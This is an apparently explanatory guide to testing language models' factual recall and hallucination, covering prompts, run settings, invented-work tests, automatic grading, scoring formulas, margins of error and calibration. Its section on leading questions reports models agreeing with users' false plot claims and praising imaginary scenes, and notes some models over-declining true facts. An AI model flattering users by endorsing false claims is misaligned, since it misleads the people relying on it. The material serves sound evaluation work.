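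Sun and colleagues used a prompt that asked for brief answers, allowed "unsure", and included two worked examples. One gave Beijing as the capital of China, and the other gave "unsure" as the capital of Wernythedia, a made-up country. When they removed the "unsure" option, ChatGPT's share of wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points. They checked only 150 questions by hand, so the true effect could easily be five points larger or smaller.

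They also tried telling GPT-4 to give its best guess on film questions about the most popular tenth of the head. Correct answers rose from 63.5% to 68.8%, wrong ones from 13.5% to 16.7%, and declined ones fell from 22.9% to 14.6%. These percentages fit a set of 96 questions, in which case GPT-4 declined eight fewer, got five more right and got three more wrong. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that GPT-4 had been answering "unsure" to a fair number of questions it could get right.

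Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested four prompts on SimpleQA that encouraged declining to different degrees. The mildest told the model to answer only if confident, and the strictest told it to be very cautious and to prefer declining to risking a wrong answer. Each prompt also included ten worked examples, with no declined questions in the mildest prompt and six in the strictest.

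Across five models, the share of correct answers fell by 80% of its average value from the most lenient prompt to the strictest. A model that averaged 10% correct, for example, might have dropped from 14% to 6%. Accuracy on the questions the models attempted rose by about half of its average. Stricter prompts made the models decline more often, but did not make them much better at picking out the questions they would get wrong. Pan and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong, which barely changed on average.

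After a first pass in which the model may decline to answer, they ask it only the declined questions again, this time instructing it not to decline. Any tester can copy this step. If a model answers "unsure" and then gives the correct name, "Bryan MacLean", it could produce the fact. If its second answer is wrong, such as "Arthur Lee", it was right to decline.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers seems to work much less well. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

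c − λ(1 − c)

which is positive only if c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 10, the model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put penalties from 0.1 to 100 in the prompt and found that models went on answering almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they compared each model's decisions with the confidence it stated. At penalties of 10 or more, the two agreed in only 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. These were exam questions, which a model can try to work out, so the result may not carry over fully to song credits.

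The same instruction can also work on one model and fail on another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to decline multiple-choice questions whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The prompt used for GPT-4o hardly affected Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Another model then wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of these, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

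If two models decline to answer at different rates under the same prompt, part of the gap may come from how well the prompt suits each model. It is best to try the wording on spare questions first, run the full test both with and without permission to decline, and publish the exact text of both prompts.

### Settings for the run

A closed-book test doesn't work if the model can search the web. Jung and Gonen (2026) note in *PHANTOMBENCH* that recent consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude search before they answer. A tester should instead use the developer interface with every tool switched off, and check the logs for search calls and cited pages. The tester can also include a few films released after the model's training cutoff. If the model names their directors, it is probably searching, or the published cutoff is wrong.

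*Thinking* can improve recall, so the same model with thinking on and off should count as two entries. Long thinking can also run into the limit on reply length. Jung and Gonen asked GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, about the dates of things that don't exist. It made up an answer in 56% of cases at the low thinking level and 38% at the medium level. However, the 38% covers only finished replies, and the model finished just 48% of its replies at the medium level. The unfinished replies may well have been the harder cases, so the drop may overstate the improvement. A tester should set a generous limit and report unfinished replies separately.

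*Temperature* should be zero to record the model's most probable answer, or the provider's default to estimate what users get. Some services don't let the tester set it, and even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical replies. Sun and colleagues used the most deterministic settings available, yet ChatGPT gave a different answer to 18% of 1,200 questions when asked again. Asking for brief answers cut this to 4%, and adding the "unsure" option with examples cut it to 1%. Some of that stability is superficial, because replying "unsure" both times counts as giving the same answer.

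Asking each question several times shows how much of a result is due to chance. At the default temperature, five or ten replies per question are enough to tell whether the model answers "Bryan MacLean" every time or only occasionally. The score should be the average over all the replies, because picking the best one would overstate the model's accuracy.

Asking for each fact in several phrasings guards against a similar kind of luck. Sun and colleagues rewrote their film questions as sentences with a blank, such as "The release year of Mr. & Mrs. Smith is _", and ChatGPT's accuracy changed by no more than half a point in any popularity group. Individual answers can still switch between right and wrong without changing the average. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) found inconsistency of more than 50% across prompts on some tests, including Med-HALT, a medical one. *Decomposed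 Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared equivalent ways of prompting for the same answer and found that disagreement between them was a strong sign of error. Its questions required several linked facts, so disagreement may be a weaker sign of error when the question asks for a single credit.

Three or four phrasings of each question are enough for most purposes, as long as they all go in the same direction, such as from a song to its writer. Asking which song Bryan MacLean wrote for *Forever Changes* goes from writer to song, which is harder. Extra phrasings don't increase the sample size, so a tester who asks about a thousand songs in four ways each should calculate the margin of error for a sample of a thousand.

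*A fresh conversation* for every question keeps earlier answers from affecting later ones. Sun and colleagues replaced the Beijing example in their prompt with a question and answer of the same type as the question being tested. ChatGPT's correct answers rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on popularity, and its wrong answers rose by 7 to 10. In a long conversation about song credits, every earlier exchange could act as such an example. The tester should also switch off any memory that carries over between conversations.

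*The exact model version* belongs in the results, along with the date and all the settings above. Many different models have been called "ChatGPT". Sun and colleagues recorded theirs as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, so later readers can tell exactly which one they tested.

### Works that do not exist

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The invented books included *Tidewater Dreams*, credited to Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, credited to Andy Weir, both real novelists. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had compiled the list with AI for a syndicated supplement and not checked the titles.

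The book *Tidewater Dreams* does not exist, so if a reader asks a chatbot who wrote it, a good reply is "I don't know of a book by that title." A test of only real works can't show whether a model would reply this way. It also rewards guessing, since a guess about a real song is sometimes right. If the song is invented, any name the model gives is wrong, so the tester doesn't need a reference answer.

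Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind in *HalluLens*. They made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing the words of real ones, and checked them against databases. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, and searched the web to make sure none existed. They then asked models about each name, using one of ten phrasings, such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." An automatic grader counted how often a model treated the name as real.

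GPT-4o answered instead of declining for 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. Llama 3.1 405B did so for 11% and 2%. But on a companion set of questions with real answers from Wikipedia, Llama declined 57% and answered 32% correctly, while GPT-4o declined 4% and answered 53% correctly. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score on invented names, so a tester should report the two results together.

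PhantomBench is larger and includes some invented creative works. Jung and Gonen joined common patterns from real names to less common words and discarded every result that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. This left 62,411 terms and names, including 441 in a category of creative works and places, such as "Rock The Great Crime" and "You Are My Heart Places". For six small open models, the table gives the percentage of replies in that category that treated the name as real.

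| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When did it appear? | Where is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 27 | 10 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 39 | 41 | 18 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56 | 94 | 93 | 89 |

Most of these models did worse when the question assumed that the work existed. Qwen 2.5 almost never confirmed that invented names were real, yet it gave locations for 18% of them. "Who wrote it?" makes the same assumption, but PhantomBench has no questions about makers, so a tester interested in credits would have to add some. Larger models can fail too. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 29% to 36% of a broader sample of 1,200 invented names as real, depending on the question.

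Jung and Gonen argue that invented names can stand in for rare real ones, which are hard to collect in large numbers. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the rate at which models declined questions about invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare real names, but only 0.322 with the rate for common names. This is good evidence about the tendency to decline, but it cannot show how often a model names the wrong songwriter for a real song.

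Many of the invented names also look odd. Human raters gave the invented events, works and places 2.6 out of 5 for how specific they seemed, compared with 3.6 for rare real ones. The book title *Tidewater Dreams* sounds much more real than the song title "You Are My Heart Places", so a model might mistake it for a real title more often.

A plausible invented title may be real, because there are so many songs. The tester should search MusicBrainz, IMDb or a book catalogue as well as the web, and add an invented album or year to the question. The *Sun-Times* titles are no longer suitable, because news reports have repeated them next to the authors' names and newer models may have learned from those reports.

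A model can decline to answer a question and still say something false in the same reply. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies in which models had declined to answer about an invented name, and 11 contained a false statement about something else.

### When the user presses a false claim

"Who wrote it?" only implies that a work exists. A user can push much harder by asserting something false about a real one. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested this with 1,000 top-rated films from IMDb and the 1,000 most downloaded novels on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books. Their method, HAUNT, has three steps:

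1. The model writes two true and two false statements about the plot of each work.
2. The model judges the statements without seeing which ones it wrote as false. It may answer "I don't know".
3. In a conversation about the work, a user describes the two false statements as favourite scenes.

The results for films show how little the second step predicts the third. The middle column leaves out answers of "I don't know".

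| Model | Judged its own statements correctly | Agreed with its own false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | very few |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Gemini and Claude were about equally good at judging the statements, but Gemini agreed with most of the false ones when a user presented them as favourite scenes. It sometimes praised the user's choice and explained why the imaginary scene was powerful. The results for novels were similar. Nobody checked all the statements against the films, so some of the "false" ones may be true, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

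In a simpler experiment, Dutta and colleagues asked 12 models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film. About 12% of the films have one. On average, the models confirmed a reference in 41% of films, and in 53% after the user insisted. GPT-5 went from 46% to 68%, much worse than its 13.3% on false scenes, perhaps because a passing remark is harder to rule out than a change to the plot. A model that resists false claims may also resist some true ones. Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed a reference in only 5% of films, so it failed to confirm more than half of the real ones.

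HAUNT deals with plots, but the same thing could happen with credits. Suppose a user asks what inspired Arthur Lee to write "Old Man". The model may have learned that MacLean wrote it and still produce a story about Lee, because the question puts Lee's name in the text the model is continuing, and because its training may favour agreeing with the user. A wrong answer then does not show that the model lacks the fact. If the user suggests MacLean and the model agrees, it may only be repeating the name, so the right answer does not show that it has learned the fact.

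Leading questions therefore belong in a separate test. The tester first asks a neutral question about each song repeatedly, in a fresh conversation each time, and keeps the songs for which the model always names the right writer. In new conversations, the tester then claims that someone else wrote each of those songs. The share of songs for which the model stops giving the right name measures how easily a user can mislead it about a fact it can recall.

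## Grading the answers and computing the rates

The tester grades each reply and then computes a rate from the grades. The choice of formula can change which model ranks higher. On one 2025 test, GPT-4o scored 34.9 and Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 under one common formula, but under another, applied to the same grades, GPT-4o scored −28.2 and Claude Opus 4 scored +2.9.

### How an automatic grader works

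The crudest method is exact match, in which a program accepts a reply only if its wording matches a reference answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared this method with human judgements of 141 replies to general-knowledge questions. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong replies, but it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%). A looser program that accepts any reply containing the reference answer rejected only 19 correct replies but accepted two wrong ones.

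Most tests therefore use a language model as the grader. The model is given the grading rules, some worked examples, the question, the reference answer and the reply, and it returns a single letter as the grade. To grade a question about who wrote a song, it only has to decide whether the reply names the same person as the reference answer, so a model can grade questions that it couldn't answer itself. The grading method has a large effect on measured accuracy. In Head-to-Tail, GPT-4's accuracy was 23.3% by exact match and 30.9% with ChatGPT as the grader.

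SimpleQA labels correct, wrong and declined replies "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". An incomplete reply that contradicts nothing also counts as "not attempted".

### Film and music answers that are hard to grade

Many songwriters, directors and authors are known by more than one name. Lana and Lilly Wachowski directed *The Matrix*, but the film credits them as "The Wachowski Brothers", and people often write "the Wachowskis". Prince wrote the Bangles' hit "Manic Monday" under the name Christopher. A grader will probably accept "the Wachowskis" even if the reference answer doesn't include it, but it may reject "Christopher" unless the tester lists the pseudonym there.

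SimpleQA's grader has instructions to ignore misspellings if the reply clearly gives the same name. This is sensible, but some people have very similar names. Paul W. S. Anderson directed *Event Horizon*, and Paul Thomas Anderson directed *Boogie Nights*, released the same year. A lenient grader could accept either man for either film, so the tester should add a warning to the reference answer in such cases.

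The table shows replies about two songs, graded under two sets of rules. The reference answers are Bryan MacLean for Love's "Old Man" and both Elton John and Bernie Taupin for "Your Song".

| Reply | Original SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| "Brian Maclean" | Correct | Correct |
| "Bryan MacLean or Arthur Lee, I'm not sure which" | Wrong | Declined |
| "Possibly Arthur Lee, but more likely Bryan MacLean" | Wrong | Correct |
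| "I'm not certain, but I think it was Arthur Lee" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Elton John" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Elton John and a lyricist whose name I don't know" | Declined | Declined |

Both sets of rules count "I think it was Arthur Lee" as wrong, which seems right, because a user who reads it will probably take Lee to be the answer.

The fifth row is harsh. In both prompts, "Malia" alone is an incorrect answer to a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children, so by the same logic "Elton John" alone is wrong for "Your Song". Sun and colleagues took the opposite approach in Head-to-Tail, where the grader's prompt includes an example that accepts "W Shakespeare" when the reference answer lists both Shakespeare and Roma Gill. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a similar rule for questions with several answers, counting a reply as correct as long as every name in it is on the list. "Elton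 John" would pass, but "Elton John and Tim Rice" would fail. This rule suits song credits better, unless the question asks for all the writers.

A reply that offers two candidates can be graded correct, wrong or declined, depending on the test's rules. "Bryan MacLean or Arthur Lee" counts as wrong under the original SimpleQA rules and as declined under the newer ones. The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has instructions to ignore hedging and accept a reply that "covers" the correct answer, so it might well mark this one correct. A model that often lists several possible songwriters would score very differently on these tests. The tester should write a rule for each hard case and publish the full grading prompt.

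### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas and colleagues looked for replies that the original grader marked inconsistently. They collected replies from several models, had the grader mark each one ten times at a high temperature, and read the replies whose grades varied most. Some of these were correct but added extra information or corrected an assumption in the question. Others gave approximate numbers, said that the information didn't exist, or avoided the question without quite refusing to answer.

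They made four changes:

- The grader now judges only the part of the reply that answers the question. It would accept "Bryan MacLean, Love's drummer", although MacLean played guitar.
- If a reply offers several candidates, the grader judges the one it settles on. If it doesn't settle on one, the grader counts it as declined.
- The prompt has more examples of ways to avoid answering, so that the grader recognises them.
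- Reference answers that are numbers now come with an accepted range. For 8,282 volunteers, the range is 8,199 to 8,365.

Because of the first change, the score does not reflect false details around a correct name. The second change matters most for questions about credits, because it removes the penalty for mentioning another name before settling on the right one. An answer that lists every plausible songwriter is still not counted as correct.

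### How often graders agree with people

Sun and colleagues checked 840 of their grader's decisions by hand and agreed with 98% of them. *Why Don't You Know?* reports 98.0% agreement on questions with a single answer and 99.3% on questions with several. Agreement was lower in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), where two people each checked the same 235 replies and the grader's decisions matched one person's on 90% and the other's on 86%. The grader's prompt had to deal with long-winded replies, which may explain some of the difference.

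A grader that agrees with human readers 98% of the time can still be mistaken about many of the answers it marks wrong. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. In a separate check, a person answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read those 56 and found that 15 were correct.

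The grader rejected 15 of about 959 correct answers, or 1.6%. Because the person answering made few mistakes, those 15 were more than a quarter of the answers marked wrong. The same will happen with a strong model on famous films. If the model names the wrong director 2% of the time, a grader that rejects 1.6% of correct answers will nearly double the model's apparent error rate.

Comparing a reply with the reference answer also fails when the reference is incomplete. Feng and colleagues had people look up the facts without seeing any reference answers. They tested a grader that saw only the references and scored each reply 0 or 1. On average, correct replies lost 0.198 points and wrong ones gained only 0.027, so most of the error made models look worse than they were.

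Feng and colleagues then built a grader that also consults Wikipedia passages when the reply doesn't match a reference. It finds the passages using only the question, so a wrong reply can't influence what it looks up. With this grader, correct replies lost only 0.082 points, but wrong ones gained 0.073. It may be useful for songs with patchy credits, but a plain comparison is probably safer for a film with one well-documented director.

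Another precaution is to use graders from several companies. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority verdict of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This reduces the influence of any one grader's biases, but it doesn't help when the reference answer omits a songwriter. The benchmark's creators discovered missing answers when many models gave the same reply and it was marked wrong.

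### The formulas

Let C be the number of correct replies, W the number of wrong ones and D the number of declined ones, with N = C + W + D.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N |
| Accuracy when attempted | C / (C + W) |
| F1 | 2C / (2C + 2W + D) |
| Share of wrong answers | W / N |
| Hallucination rate | W / (W + D) |
| Net score | 100 × (C − W) / N |

F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy (a) and accuracy when attempted (b), 2ab / (a + b). It stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. Net score ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores zero.

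*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the last two measures for a test of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. It adds a fourth grade for answers that are accurate but have the wrong level of detail. These answers count as neither correct nor wrong, but the denominators include them.

Haas and colleagues published the results below in 2025. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, so the table only illustrates how the measures behave. The shares of wrong answers, net scores and hallucination rates are calculated from their figures for accuracy and attempts. All columns except net score are percentages, with F1 on the same scale.

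| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when attempted | F1 | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 | 55.6 | +11.7 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 | +7.2 | 89 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 52.0 | 51.9 | +3.9 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 40.1 | 39.9 | −19.7 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 | −28.2 | 95 |
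| DeepSeek R1 | 32.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 | 33.9 | 33.3 | −31.0 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 | +2.9 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.7 | 28.2 | −41.3 | 96 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 24.6 | −5.8 | 28 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 | −50.5 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 66.1 | 36.9 | 18.7 | −8.9 | 24 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 24.2 | 14.4 | −21.8 | 36 |
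| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2 | 73.8 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 | −63.6 | 82 |

### Why GPT-4o wins on F1 and loses on net score

GPT-4o attempted 97.0% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%, a difference of 61.5 points. GPT-4o had 15.2 points more correct answers and 46.3 points more wrong ones, so its extra attempts were in effect right about 25% of the time (15.2 / 61.5). Whether those attempts help or hurt its score depends on how often an extra attempt must be right to raise the score.

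Attempting more questions raises the net score only if more than half of the extra answers are correct, because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds. Only 25% of GPT-4o's extra answers were correct, so they lowered its net score considerably.

For F1, the bar is much lower. Suppose that a model answers one more question instead of declining it, and let q be its chance of being right. The numerator of F1 rises by 2q on average and the denominator by 1. F1 therefore improves whenever

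q > F1 / 2

with F1 written as a fraction. For Claude Opus 4, with an F1 of 0.283, any guess with more than a 14% chance of being right would raise the score. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing always pays under F1 when the model is more than 50% sure, but for a weak model it can pay at far lower confidence.

Net score also has a weakness. A model that declined every question would come fifth in the table. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have come fourth of 36 in AA-Omniscience, and they suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a future version. No single score can replace the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers, from which readers can calculate all the other scores.

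### Several meanings of "hallucination rate"

Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct. Sun and colleagues use the same name for a different rate, which divides wrong or partly wrong answers by all questions. A third option is to divide by attempted questions only.

| Wrong answers divided by | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63% | 16% |
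| Attempted questions | 65% | 46% |
| Responses that were not correct | 95% | 20% |

Anyone comparing figures from two papers should check the denominator first, then the prompt. Jackson and colleagues tell models that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer, but other tests may not.

The hallucination rate in the last row measures how often a model gives a wrong name, rather than declining to answer, when it doesn't give the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 98%, among the highest in the test, because it almost never declined. It also gave the most correct answers and had the best net score. The share of all questions a chatbot answers wrongly is the most direct measure of how often it will name the wrong songwriter.

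### How much a wrong answer should cost

Net score assumes that a wrong name does exactly as much harm as a right name does good. To use a different assumption, subtract L points for a wrong answer instead of one. Suppose that a user wants answers only when the chance of being right is above some threshold t. At exactly that chance, answering and declining should be equally good, so the expected score for answering should be zero:

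t − (1 − t) × L = 0

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, which produces the net score. A threshold of 0.75 gives 3 (OpenAI's 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), and 0.9 gives 9. A tester who wants to avoid negative marks can instead give t points for declining, where t is the threshold, and none for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that this is the same scheme on a different scale.

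The table gives the points per 100 questions for the two models at each threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34.4 | 19.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −28.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −153.4 | −29.7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −529.0 | −127.5 |

The two models swap ranks at a threshold of about 0.25, the fraction of GPT-4o's extra attempts that were right. At 0.75 and above, a user would be better off asking neither model, at least on questions this hard.

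To choose t, a user can estimate L, the number of right names it would take to make up for one wrong name, and set t to L / (1 + L). In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, L is zero and any guess is worth having. Someone making a playlist may lose about as much time to a wrong name as they save with a right one, so t is around 0.5. For a printed concert programme, one wrong credit might outweigh nine correct ones, which puts t at 0.9. A company that pays royalties to the people a model names should set t higher still, unless someone checks every name. With reliable checking, a wrong name wastes little more than the time needed to correct it, so a lower threshold makes sense.

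A tester with many kinds of users can report the score at several thresholds. Ideally, the question includes the penalty so that the model can adjust how often it declines. Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly often enough, and all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

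### How large the margin of error is

A test covers only a sample of all the songs that it could ask about. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty that this causes. For a share p measured on n independent questions, the standard error is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 × SE. Suppose that a model names the wrong songwriter for 30% of songs.

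| Questions | 95% margin | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.4 points | 23.6% to 36.4% |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | 27.2% to 32.8% |
| 4,000 | ±1.4 points | 28.6% to 31.4% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The formula is unreliable when there are very few errors. If a model makes no mistakes on 200 songs, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true error rate could easily be as high as 1.5%.

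The n in the formula is the denominator of the rate. Claude Opus 4 attempted only about 355 of the 1,000 questions, so its accuracy when attempted has a margin of about 5 points. Net score needs a different formula because each answer counts as 1, 0 or −1. With c and w as the shares of correct and wrong answers, its standard error is

SE = √((c + w − (c − w)²) / n)

or 100 times that on the net-score scale. Claude Opus 4's score of +2.9 has a margin of 3.7, so the test can't show that its true score is above zero. Its lead of 31 points over GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance.

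These margins assume that the questions are independent, which they aren't if a test asks about ten songs by each of 100 songwriters. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for questions in the same group:

SE(grouped) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. In the extreme case where a model gets either all or none of each songwriter's songs right, the 1,000 questions give an estimate only as precise as 100 independent questions would. The margin of error on a 30% error rate is then 9 points instead of 3. On one real reading test with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

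*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of error of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5.

Asking each question several times reduces the standard error, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where the questions are evenly spread from very easy to very hard, getting two replies per question instead of one reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and getting four reduces it by half. More replies can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of songs is still random.

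### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A is wrong on 300 of 1,000 songs and model B on 270. If the tester treats these as separate surveys, the difference is 3 points with a margin of error of 4, so it could easily be chance. But both models answered the same questions, and some songs are hard for every model. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes much of this shared variation.

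Say that both models were wrong on 200 songs, only A on 100 and only B on 70. The 200 shared errors tell the tester nothing about which model is better. With a as the number of songs that only A got wrong and b as the number that only B got wrong, the standard error of the difference is

SE(paired) = √(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

This gives 1.3 points and a margin of 2.5. The difference is still 3 points, but the range is now 0.5 to 5.5, which is reasonable evidence that B makes fewer mistakes.

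Averaging over repeated replies makes the comparison even more precise. On a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that averaging cut the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2. Others can make paired comparisons only if they have the grade for every question, so the tester should publish those grades as well as the totals.

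### Checking the grades by hand

Adding questions reduces sampling error but not the error from a grader that keeps making the same mistake. To measure the grader's error, people have to read some of the replies. At least two people should judge each of these replies independently, without seeing the grader's decision or the model's name.

The study by Feng and colleagues is a good model. They graded 998 replies automatically and chose 400 for people to check. These were all 167 on which their new grader disagreed with at least one of three others, plus 233 drawn at random from the rest. They gave the random ones more weight to account for the replies left unchecked. Two people looked up the facts for each reply, and a third settled the 44 cases (11%) in which they disagreed. Since careful people disagree this often, a tester shouldn't expect perfect agreement from a grader.

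The tester can then use the audit to correct the error rate. Suppose that the grader marked 600 of 1,000 replies correct, 300 wrong and 100 declined. The tester checks 100 of the replies marked wrong and finds that eight were right. Of 100 marked correct, two were wrong, and the declined replies have no errors. The corrected number of wrong answers is

300 × 0.92 + 600 × 0.02 = 288

so the share of wrong answers falls from 30% to 28.8%. The audit is itself a small sample and adds a margin of about 2.3 points, which is larger than the correction. In this case, the audit's main use is to show that the grader isn't badly off. If the tester had found 30 correct replies among the 100 marked wrong, the better course would be to fix the grading prompt or the reference answers and grade everything again.

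## Measuring whether the model's confidence tracks its accuracy

An error rate describes a model's answers as a whole, but a user with a single answer needs to know whether to trust it. A confidence score helps if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The tester can get a score by asking the model for a percentage, counting how often it repeats an answer when asked the same question several times, or reading the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

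### How to obtain each score

To get *a stated percentage*, a tester only has to add a request for one to the question, as in the SimpleQA test by Wei and colleagues. This works with any chatbot, but the wording affects the number. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash each re-rate 99 of their own trivia answers under reworded prompts. One prompt asked for the chance that the answer was right, another for the chance that it was wrong. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers moved from one side of an 80% threshold to the other.

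Measuring confidence by *agreement among repeated answers* takes more calls to the model. The tester asks the same question several times in fresh conversations, groups the replies that name the same person, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If six of eight replies name Bryan MacLean, the confidence is 75%.

Small samples overstate how often a model gives its most common answer. If a model names each of two people half the time, the more frequent name in a sample of eight replies will still make up 64% of them on average, because the tester picks whichever name happened to come up more. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one batch of replies to choose the answer and a second to measure its frequency.

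*Token probabilities* need only one run. The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it:

P(name) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If "Bryan" has a probability of 0.6 and "MacLean" has a probability of 0.95 after it, the full name has a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The prompt should ask for the name alone, because otherwise some of the probability goes to answers like "It was Bryan MacLean", which start with a different token.

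Anyone can read these probabilities in an open model, but providers of closed models often withhold them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model returns them only with thinking switched off, and the original GPT-5 models return an error. A developer reports in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that the request worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI also allows the temperature setting on GPT-5.2 only with thinking switched off, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected the setting in the test by Meyer and colleagues. For many closed models, then, testers can use only stated percentages and repeated answers at the provider's default temperature.

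### Calibration and the reliability curve

A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To check this, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. This plot is the *reliability curve*. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve lies below it.

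*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

A confidence score can have a low ECE without helping to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy. If the model is right about 63% of songs and always states 63%, its ECE is zero, but right and wrong names get the same score.

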